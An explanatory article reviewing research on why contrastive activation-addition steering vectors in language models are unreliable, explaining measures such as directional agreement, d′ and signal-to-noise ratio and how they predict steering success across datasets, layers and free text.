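# Why steering vectors are unreliable: inconsistent directions in activation differences

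## What is a steering vector, and what does it mean for one to be unreliable?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely, such as flattery, refusing requests or a preference for quick rewards. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, needs only a few hundred examples, and takes minutes on a single graphics card. It is part of representation engineering, the practice of reading and changing a model's internal representations.

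Steering vectors often fail, though. They have almost no effect on some behaviours, and even where they work on average, they can push the model away from the intended behaviour on many individual questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering vectors work worst when the examples used to build the vector point in inconsistent directions.

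### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, the open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

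An activation can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the idea that some directions in this space carry meaning, which for language models is called the linear representation hypothesis. The standard illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, that they encode nearly all features this way. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false. For steering to work, the same direction must also apply across different prompts, and moving further along it must strengthen the behaviour.

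The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

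### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method that most of the reliability research examines. CAA averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts to reduce noise, whereas an earlier technique used a single pair.

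Braun's thesis illustrates the procedure with a question from the myopic-reward dataset, which tests for a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. The question offers a choice between 100 dollars after a week (option A) and 10 dollars now (option B), so B matches the target behaviour.

1. Make two copies of the question. Append the answer B to one and the answer A to the other, so that the texts differ only in the final letter.
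2. Run the model on each copy and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. For Llama 2 7B Chat this is usually layer 13.
3. Subtract the activation for A from the activation for B. The result is the activation difference for this question.
4. Do the same for the other training questions (Braun uses 250) and take the mean. That mean is the steering vector.
5. At test time, give the model a new question with no answer attached, and add the steering vector, scaled by a chosen number, to the residual stream at the same layer.

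In symbols, with x for a question, y⁺ for the matching answer, y⁻ for the non-matching one and a(x, y) for the recorded activation:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Steering replaces an activation a with a + λs, where λ is the steering multiplier. A multiplier of 1 adds the vector unscaled, and a negative multiplier pushes away from the behaviour. Because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, s is also the average matching activation minus the average non-matching activation.

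Subtraction cancels whatever the two copies have in common, including the wording of the question. It leaves the contrast between impatient and patient and the contrast between the letters B and A, which cannot be separated using a single pair. Researchers therefore randomise which letter carries the matching answer, so that the letter contrast points one way in about half the pairs and the opposite way in the rest, and should roughly cancel when the differences are averaged. The mean is then supposed to represent the behaviour, but averaging does not guarantee this, because any set of differences has a mean, however scattered they are.

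### Measuring the effect

Most of the questions come from the Model-Written Evaluations, which Ethan Perez and colleagues released in 2022. A language model wrote the questions, about 1,000 for each behaviour, and they cover more than 100 categories, from political views to the wish to avoid shutdown. Every question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that does not. In some datasets the options are two statements labelled A and B; in others the model answers Yes or No to a statement. The matching answer can be No. For example, in a dataset on manipulating people to reach a goal, one statement is a promise to be open about one's motives, which a manipulative model would reject.

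Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measure the model's leaning on a question by the logit difference:

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A positive value means the matching answer is the more probable one, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues chose this measure over probability because they expected it to respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

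The steering effect size is the logit difference with steering minus the logit difference without it. A question with a negative effect size is an anti-steerable sample, and the fraction of such samples in a test set measures how unreliable the vector is. On the first question of an invented six-question test set, steering raises the matching answer's logit from 14.0 to 15.5 and lowers the other answer's from 16.0 to 15.0.

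| Question | Logit difference without steering | With steering | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Mean | −0.83 | 0.00 | +0.83 |

Steering moved the model the wrong way on a third of the questions, and on question 6 the model would have given the matching answer without steering. The mean effect is still clearly positive, so a paper that reported only the bottom row would count this as a success.

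Tan and colleagues also wanted a score that does not hang on one choice of multiplier. They steer with seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, plot the mean logit difference against the multiplier, and fit a straight line by least squares. The slope is the steerability score. As these multipliers are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the formula is short:

S = (1/7) Σ λₖ m̄(λₖ)

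Here m̄(λₖ) is the mean logit difference at multiplier λₖ. A high S means that increasing the multiplier reliably raises this mean. Like the mean effect size, S can hide anti-steerable samples, because the slope for a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its questions. Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each question, which is necessary to detect these samples. Braun and colleagues use "steerability" more broadly, to cover both the size of the effect and its reliability.

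### What researchers knew before 2025

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, with 290 to 1,000 training pairs and 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Many of the effects were large. In the smaller model, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.64 to 0.91 for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's goals) and from 0.30 to 0.75 for coordination with other AI systems. The vectors did little harm to general knowledge. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the larger model's average probability for the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector and its sign. Larger multipliers, however, damaged the quality of free text.

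In the same results, adding a steering vector sometimes slightly reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.69 to 0.62, and adding the myopic-reward vector lowered that of the myopic answer from 0.75 to 0.73. Subtracting the vectors lowered these probabilities further, to 0.54 and 0.40, so a line fitted to the three points still slopes upward for both behaviours, and by that measure the vectors work. The myopic-reward vector did better on open-ended answers, which GPT-4 graded from 0 to 10. Adding it raised the average score from 1.65 to 4.38. All of these figures are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers moved the wrong way.

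Tan and colleagues tested for this on 40 datasets, nearly all from the model-written collection. They used 40 per cent of each dataset for training, 10 per cent for choosing settings and 50 per cent for testing. They steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B at layer 21, two chat models that differ in size, architecture and training data.

For every behaviour, the scores of individual questions varied widely, and some were below zero. In several datasets almost half the questions were anti-steerable. The scores formed a single cluster on a corrigibility dataset with a high median but two clusters on myopic-reward, a pattern one would expect if the vector were tracking something other than impatience. To check whether a badly chosen layer was to blame, Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

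Part of the spread came from the answer tokens. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that A was the matching answer as often as B, and Yes as often as No where they applied, but the vectors still worked better on some formats than on others. Steering was easier on one corrigibility dataset when the matching answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset when it was A. Across datasets, steering tended to work better when the matching answer was Yes, though with many exceptions, and there was no consistent preference between A and B.

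Here the response to steering depends on the answer token, and neither balancing the data nor recalibrating the logits removes this dependence. A model's fixed preference for answering A is a different, more familiar problem. It shifts the logit difference equally with and without steering, so it drops out of the effect size. The answer format accounted for a large share of the variance between questions in some datasets, but most of the variance remained unexplained in others.

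More surprisingly, datasets that produced effective steering vectors for Llama tended to do so for Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.769 (1 would mean an identical ordering). When Tan and colleagues changed the system or user prompt between training and testing, the correlation was 0.586. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. That seems right, but a dataset combines a behaviour, a style of question and a set of answer options, and the correlation doesn't show which of these matters. The amount of variation between questions within a dataset was less consistent across the two models, with a correlation of 0.465. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, and most of its analysis covered only two models.

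*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families: DoLa, which contrasts a model's predictions at different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which compress worked examples of a task into a single vector. Their results also varied widely between models and tasks. With default settings, function vectors recovered 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only a fifth of the model–task combinations.

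Tan and colleagues suggested possible reasons why some behaviours could not be steered. The datasets might be too small or too low in quality, the model might not represent the behaviour as a direction, or what people call one behaviour might be several separate things inside the model. They tested none of these explanations, so it remained unclear why some behaviours can be steered well and others cannot.

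## How does disagreement between activation differences predict failure?

Braun and colleagues studied why some datasets yield good steering vectors and others bad ones. They used 36 of Tan and colleagues' datasets and one of their models, Llama 2 7B Chat, again steered at layer 13. For each dataset, they built a CAA vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions at a multiplier of 1. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly best. The analysis below uses the standard one, which ends with the answer.

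About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. On the six most steerable datasets, the mean effect size was 2.74, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 15, but 17.5 per cent of the questions were still anti-steerable. On the six least steerable, the mean effect size was 0.29, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and 48.3 per cent of the questions were anti-steerable.

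### Directional agreement and cancellation

Write Δᵢ for the activation difference of training question i and, as before, s for the steering vector. Directional agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the differences and the vector:

A = (1/N) Σ cos(Δᵢ, s)

One could instead average the cosine between differences over all pairs of questions. This pairwise cosine gives much lower numbers for the same data. For example, if two differences of length 1 point 60 degrees to the left and right of an axis, the angle between them is 120 degrees and their pairwise cosine is −0.5. Their mean lies along the axis, 60 degrees from each, so the directional agreement is +0.5. With many differences of equal length, the average pairwise cosine is roughly the square of the agreement. An agreement of 0.48 then corresponds to a pairwise cosine of about 0.23, and an agreement of 0.19 to about 0.03, the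 cosine of nearly a right angle.

In the two-vector example, the sideways parts of the two differences are equal and opposite, so averaging cancels them and leaves only the parts along the axis. The mean has length 0.5. If the differences point 80 degrees to either side of the axis, more of each one cancels, and both the length of the mean and the agreement fall to 0.17.

It is no accident that the length and the agreement are the same number. The squared length of the steering vector is its dot product with itself, and s is the mean of the differences, so

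‖s‖² = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ · s = (1/N) Σ ‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖ cos(Δᵢ, s)

Dividing both sides by ‖s‖ gives

‖s‖ = (1/N) Σ ‖Δᵢ‖ cos(Δᵢ, s)

If every difference has the same length r, the right-hand side is r times A, and therefore

A = ‖s‖ / r

If the activation differences all have the same length, their directional agreement equals the steering vector's length divided by that shared length. When the lengths vary, dividing the steering vector's length by the mean difference length still gives an average of the cosines, but longer differences count more.

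Braun plots the inverse of this ratio in the thesis, dividing the length of each difference by the length of the steering vector. The mean of these values can't fall below 1, and it equals 1 only if all the differences point the same way. It is near 2 for the most steerable datasets, so their steering vectors are about half the average length of the differences. For the least steerable datasets it is above 4, so the steering vectors are less than a quarter of that length.

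Braun and colleagues report agreement figures that fit this well. They ranked the datasets by Tan and colleagues' steerability score and averaged the agreement over groups of six. The last column below shows each average as an angle.

| Steerability rank | Mean directional agreement | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (most steerable) | 0.48 | 61° |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 65° |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 70° |
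| 19–24 | 0.29 | 73° |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 75° |
| 31–36 (least steerable) | 0.19 | 79° |

Even in the best group, a typical difference lies about 60 degrees from the vector meant to represent it. That is fairly close for 4,096 dimensions, which leave a lot of room for unrelated variation. If the 250 differences pointed in random directions, the agreement would be about 0.06 rather than zero, because each difference contributes a little to the mean.

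### Separation along the steering direction

The other measure in the study ignores the pairs and looks at two clouds of points, the activations for matching answers and those for non-matching answers. The steering vector runs from the mean of the non-matching cloud to the mean of the matching one, and the difference-of-means line is the infinite line through both means. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto this line, which reduces 4,096 numbers to one. With μ for the point midway between the two means, the position of an activation a is

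κ = 2 (a − μ) · s / ‖s‖²

This scale puts the non-matching mean at −1 and the matching mean at +1 for every dataset. Adding the steering vector with a multiplier of 1 moves every activation 2 units up the line, which shifts the non-matching mean to the matching mean but doesn't change how spread out the activations are.

The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation σ, which is the square root of the average of the two variances. As the means are always 2 apart on this scale,

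d′ = 2 / σ

If σ is 0.25, d′ is 8 and the midpoint between the means is four standard deviations from each. If the clouds are bell-shaped, only about 3 activations in 100,000 fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If σ is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and about 31 per cent of activations fall on the wrong side. About 16 per cent of the activations for non-matching answers lie beyond the matching mean before any steering. An activation's position on the line is then only weakly related to which answer the model has just read.

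Two of the real datasets look much like these cases. In a corrigibility dataset, the most steerable of the 36, the activations cluster tightly around −1 and +1 with no overlap. In a dataset about average utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise average well-being), they spread over several units in both directions and overlap heavily.

Agreement can change while d′ stays the same, because only agreement depends on which matching activation is paired with which non-matching one. For example, two questions might have activations that all lie on the line. For question 1, the non-matching answer is at −3 and the matching answer is at −1. For question 2, they are at +1 and +3. Both differences are +2, so the agreement is perfect, but σ is 2 and d′ is only 1. If the pairs are swapped so that −3 goes with +3 and +1 goes with −1, the differences become +6 and −2, and the agreement drops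 to 0. The steering vector is still +2 and d′ is still 1, because the two means and the two spreads haven't changed.

Weighing people before and after a meal gives the same pattern. Everyone gains about the same amount, so comparing each person's two weights easily detects the change. But body weights vary so much that nobody could tell from a single weight whether that person had eaten.

Conversely, agreement can be modest while the two clouds stay well separated along the line, if the differences scatter only at right angles to it. This is how the most steerable datasets can have an agreement of only about 0.5 and almost no overlap.

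### How well the measures predict steering

Across the 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with mean effect size and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable samples. Datasets with higher d′ also had significantly larger effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. Directional agreement and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.71 with each other. Both can be computed before any steering, using only the activations already recorded to build the vector.

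These correlations are strong for such simple measures, but a correlation of −0.78 accounts for only about 60 per cent of the variance in the datasets' ranks. The datasets are also not fully independent, as five concern self-awareness and three concern coordination with other AI systems or copies of the model. Because the correlations compare whole datasets, they don't show whether steering has the opposite of its intended effect on the same kinds of questions whose activation differences point away from the vector. Braun also stresses that the correlations don't establish a cause. High agreement and good steering might both result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour, which nobody can yet observe or control directly.

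Steering vectors for the more steerable datasets also converge with fewer training pairs. Braun measured this by drawing random subsets of the pairs, 25 times for each subset size, and comparing the resulting vectors with one built from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

This is largely a consequence of agreement and not separate evidence. If the differences are independent and equally long, the cosine similarity between the mean of n differences and the mean they would settle on is roughly

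A / √(A² + (1 − A²)/n)

A dataset with an agreement of 0.48 needs about 30 pairs to reach 0.95, and one with an agreement of 0.19 needs about 250. This bears on one of Tan and colleagues' suggestions, that some datasets might be too small, because 250 pairs give a fairly accurate estimate of the mean difference even for a typical low-agreement dataset. However, that mean represents the individual differences badly.

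Two datasets in the thesis's appendix have stable vectors that steer poorly, so consistent activation differences do not guarantee a useful vector. Most datasets near the bottom of the ranking have unstable vectors. For ranks 30 to 36, the average similarity between subset vectors and the full vector lies between 0.19 and 0.69, except at rank 32, where it is 0.90. Rank 29 reaches 0.87, about as high as the five most steerable datasets. Going by the order in which Braun plots the datasets, rank 32 is myopic-reward, and rank 29 is a dataset on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to trust a near-perfect predictor. The examples in these two datasets may agree on something other than the behaviour, as Tan and colleagues' results on myopic-reward already suggested.

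Braun also checked whether steering fails because the activation differences vary in length, rather than direction. If some questions needed a steering vector ten times as long as others, no single multiplier would suit them all. But the lengths form a single, roughly bell-shaped cluster in every dataset, and relative to their mean they vary about as much in the steerable datasets as in the unsteerable ones. In his thesis defence, Braun summarised the result as showing that lengths are not predictive, but his plots show that the differences are longer on average in the more steerable datasets.

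A further check concerned the choice of line. Two clouds can overlap along the difference-of-means line and still be easy to tell apart along some other direction. Braun tried two standard ways of finding one. Logistic regression fits the direction that best predicts which cloud an activation belongs to. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference between the means and corrects it for the shape of the clouds, giving less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway:

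w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ_W is the covariance within the clouds, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the matching and non-matching means. If the clouds were perfectly round, w would point the same way as the steering vector.

The d′ values along the logistic regression direction correlated significantly with those along the difference-of-means line. The values from linear discriminant analysis correlated with those from logistic regression, but not significantly with those along the difference-of-means line. Braun's conclusion that separation predicts reliability whichever projection one uses therefore goes further than the results allow. The test was also weak, because Braun fitted each direction to 500 matching and 500 non-matching activations and then measured the separation on the same 1,000 points. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even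 if their labels are random. The data support the narrower claim that steering works better when the activations separate along the direction in which the vector pushes them.

### Is a short vector the real problem?

Cancellation makes a steering vector shorter as well as less representative. At a multiplier of 1, steering shifts the activations by the vector's length, so a dataset with low agreement gets a smaller shift. If two datasets have differences of equal length, a vector with an agreement of 0.48 is about 2.5 times as long as one with an agreement of 0.19. The real gap is probably wider, since the steerable datasets also tend to have longer differences. Some of the correlation between agreement and effect size could therefore be due to vector length. Length also affects Tan and colleagues' steerability score, which uses the same range of multipliers for every vector. A fairer comparison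 would rescale all the vectors to the same length before testing them.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, offer some indirect evidence. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. Steering success did not correlate with what they call vector separation (−0.045). If vector separation is the length of the vector, the result suggests that longer vectors are not generally better. But they describe the measure in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, so the result can't settle whether length matters.

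In the same paper, adding training examples shrank the raw difference between positive and negative activations but improved steering, and the vectors from larger datasets worked best at higher multipliers. We would expect this if averaging over more examples cancels more noise. The vector would become shorter and more accurate, and it would need a larger multiplier to make up for the lost length.

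But length does not explain why steering reverses some answers. For a small push, the effect on a question is roughly the multiplier times g · s, where g is the direction in activation space that raises that question's logit difference fastest. Halving the length of s halves this effect but does not change its sign. In the invented six-question test set from the previous section, a vector half as long would have a mean effect of about 0.42 instead of 0.83 and would still move two of the six questions the wrong way. Yet agreement predicts the share of anti-steerable samples at least as well as it predicts the size of the effect.

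This reasoning holds only if the model responds roughly in proportion to the size of the steering vector. A large enough vector could reverse an answer that a small one improves. If that explained the reversals, the longest vectors should cause the most, but the steerable datasets have the longest vectors and the fewest reversals.

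## Do the measures work for other models, layers and free text?

Braun and colleagues' correlations come from one 2023 model, steered at one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, steered six newer chat models: Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion), Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their 38 multiple-choice datasets consist of 26 from the model-written collection, five on telling true statements from false ones, and seven on safety topics such as illegal activities and physical health. They built a CAA vector from half of each dataset and computed Tan and colleagues' steerability score on the other half. They counted each combination of a dataset and a layer as one observation.

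Directional agreement correlated with steerability in all six models, with Pearson correlations from 0.63 to 0.82. A signal-to-noise ratio did about as well:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator is the total variance of the matching activations plus that of the non-matching ones, summed over all coordinates. The ratio is a close relative of d′, whose square divides the same numerator by the variance along the difference-of-means line only. It is also tied to directional agreement. If the activation differences had equal lengths and the two activations in a pair varied independently, the agreement A would satisfy

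A² = SNR / (1 + SNR)

Real pairs share a question, so subtraction removes some of the variance and makes the agreement higher than this formula gives. The link still explains why the two measures rise and fall together.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also tried two measures that are more complex. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two clouds of activations separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the activation differences vary in. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability.

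| Measure | Range over the six models | Comparing datasets, with layer controlled | Comparing layers, with dataset controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement predicts slightly better in every model, as measured by rank correlation. The difference is too small to matter much.

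The last two columns control for layer and for dataset. Controlling for layer removes each layer's average, which leaves a comparison between datasets like the one Braun and colleagues made. Controlling for dataset leaves a comparison between layers, where the rank correlation for both leading measures drops to 0.56. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. The prediction is therefore better established for datasets than for layers.

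### Vector length and spread

Low agreement produces short vectors, which might be why it predicts weak steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai checked this on the 26 model-written datasets by separately correlating the two parts of the signal-to-noise ratio, squared length and spread, with steerability. In the Qwen and Gemma models, squared length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72. In the Llama models it had almost none, at 0.12 and −0.03, although the rank correlations were 0.44 and 0.49. The full ratio reached 0.65 and 0.70 in the Llama models and correlated more strongly than length alone in every model except Qwen 3 4B. So length accounts for part of the prediction, and dividing by the spread adds information. They did not rescale the vectors to a common length, which would have been a more direct test.

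These figures help explain why Bas and Novak found no link between vector separation and steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, the same model in which squared length had a correlation of −0.03. Their predictor was a gap either between activations or between trait scores, and neither measures how consistently the activation differences point in the same direction or how much the two clouds of activations overlap.

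They also used a different outcome, the average trait score after steering, without subtracting the score before it, so a behaviour that the model already shows would count as a success. The result is a good reason not to pick behaviours by the size of the difference, but it doesn't test directional agreement or d′.

### A test with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a behaviour in a real model, if there is one. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore generated artificial activations with a known direction v₀:

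x = α v₀ + Σ βᵢ vᵢ

The other vectors vᵢ are distracting features. In most settings there are 10 or 100 times as many features as dimensions, so the features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The weight α is on average between 0.2 and 1.8 higher in positive examples than in negative ones. Each example has between 20 and 120 active distracting features, and their weights come from the same distribution in both classes.

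In each of 6,000 runs, Bhattarai and Alhanai computed a steering vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity with the true direction, v₀. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.90 with directional agreement. Both measures depended only weakly on how crowded the space was, with rank correlations of −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the maximum overlap between features. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that the measures reflect how well the vector matches the true direction, and that this is why they predict steering.

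But the high correlation follows largely from the set-up. The distracting features have the same average in both classes, so only sampling error can move the steering vector away from v₀. This error grows as the differences agree less. In real datasets, sampling error is usually small. By the convergence formula in the previous section, the cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 with 400 pairs, even when agreement is 0.19, the average for Braun and colleagues' least steerable group. A real vector can also go wrong because the examples differ consistently in something other than the behaviour, or because different questions need different directions. The artificial data contain neither problem, so they can't show whether the measures would detect either one.

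### Choosing a layer

The best layer for steering varies with the model and the behaviour, and researchers usually find it by trying many. Computing d′ requires no steering, so it might replace much of this search. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested this on five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. A full search over 22 layers and five multipliers took 110 steered runs per behaviour. They compared it with two smaller searches. One steered only at the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs). The other steered at each of the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the one that did best on 50 validation questions (15 runs).

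On multiple-choice questions, the top layer gave a median of 83 per cent of the full search's improvement, and the top three gave 97 per cent. In Gemma, for instance, steering at the top layer raised the share of myopic answers from 0.24 to 0.98, the same as the full search.

Some results were weaker than the medians. For hallucination (here, inventing details instead of rejecting a false premise), the top three layers raised the share of matching answers from 0.32 to 0.76 in Gemma, while the full search reached 0.96. In Llama, the top three layers reached 0.66 and the full search 0.80. Steering Llama for sycophancy at the top-ranked layer lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop of only two answers on the 50 test questions. The full search reached only 0.88.

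Hallucination also had a high d′, at 5 to 6, whereas survival instinct never rose above 1.9. Yet the top-ranked layers came closer to the full search on survival instinct than on hallucination. A high d′ on a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that d′ will rank layers well for that dataset.

Hundia and colleagues did not compare their chosen layers with random ones, which might also do well if many layers work. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compared selected layers with random ones on six behaviours from the model-written collection, using a fixed multiplier of 1. One selector it tested picks the layer by a separation score that rises with d′. Another, from *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025), adds directional agreement to that score. The table gives the average probability (%) of the matching answer when steering at one layer.

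| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separation only | Separation plus agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

Choosing a layer by separation alone did worse than choosing one at random in three of the five models, though in two of them only by about 0.3 percentage points. Adding agreement improved on separation alone in four models, but the gains over a random layer were mostly small. Hundia and colleagues probably got better results partly because they tuned the multiplier for each layer and, in the 15-run version, could discard two poor layers out of three. They also excluded the first ten layers from the start.

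The selector that Nguyen and colleagues propose is harder to reconcile with the original finding. It favours layers where the activation differences are most spread out, as measured by the length of the shortest tree that connects them. In one version, they first rescale every difference to length 1, so the score depends only on direction. It then tends to be higher when the directions disagree more. This version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, lost four and tied one. The comparisons covered five models, each with one, two or three steered layers.

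Most of the large gains came from Qwen 2.5 3B. Nguyen and colleagues steered that model towards conscientiousness at three layers. The probability of the matching answer was 51.6 per cent with the layers LayerNavigator selected (21 to 23) and 84.9 per cent with those their own method selected (33 to 35, at the end of the network). Late layers may work well in multiple-choice tests simply because a vector added there acts almost directly on the answer's logit. Even so, these results are evidence against a general rule that the layer with the highest agreement is the best one to steer, although *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found strong steering more often at high-agreement layers.

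Separation at a layer also doesn't show whether the rest of the network will respond to a change there. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a classifier trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The classifier can use any direction that separates the classes, so this result doesn't test d′ itself.

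Billa had more success with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which token it makes most likely. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the lens's accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both accuracy and steering effect are near zero. The method also needs a single correct next token, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have.

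### Free text

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which has one token at which to record an activation, a written answer has many, so Hundia and colleagues built vectors in three ways. They ran each of 128 training prompts with two system prompts, one to make the model show the behaviour and one to make it do the opposite. They then built vectors from the average activation over the response, from the activation at the last token of the response, and from the activation at the last token of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the steered answers, and Hundia and colleagues excluded settings that produced too much broken text.

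| Where the activations come from | Top layer by d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The percentages are again medians of the improvement that the full search achieved. With averaged activations, choosing layers by d′ worked about as well as it did for multiple-choice questions. The main exception was survival instinct, for which the top three layers in Llama reached 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the full search reached 0.76. Each test set had only 32 prompts, so individual scores are imprecise.

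The d′ values also aren't comparable between ways of building the vector. With activations from the end of the prompt, the highest d′ for a behaviour ranged from 5.2 to 29.3, whereas with averaged activations it never exceeded 6.9. Yet the prompt-based vectors gave a less reliable top layer. This is probably because the two system prompts for a behaviour differ in the same way in every pair, which makes the activations easy to separate by the wording of the instruction, whatever the model goes on to write.

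### Individual answers

In the thesis, Braun suggested that an activation's position on the difference-of-means line could indicate whether the model is showing the behaviour. Hundia and colleagues tested this on single answers. They steered the model, recorded its answer, and then ran it again on the full text without steering. They predicted that the answer showed the behaviour if its activation fell on the behaviour's side of the midpoint.

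They scored these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the coefficient was between 0.92 and 1.00 for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, whose highest d′ values were 5 or more. It was between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, which had d′ values of 2.5 or less.

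The method failed on free text, where most scores were close to chance, even for prompt-based vectors with a very high d′. Nearly all the high scores came from cases where every steered answer showed the behaviour. The coefficient was undefined in those cases, so Hundia and colleagues reported accuracy, but such cases can't show that the method distinguishes successes from failures.

Even where the multiple-choice results are good, the method needs the answer that the model gave after steering. It can therefore check whether steering worked on a question, but it can't predict on which questions steering will backfire.

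### Vectors that separate well and steer backwards

A vector that separates positive from negative examples very well can still steer the model in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors, which reduce the behaviour when added and increase it when subtracted. One example is a wealth-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B. A randomly chosen positive example scores higher along it than a negative one 97 per cent of the time, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers falls steadily as the multiplier rises. An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average, unlike a vector that merely has some anti-steerable samples.

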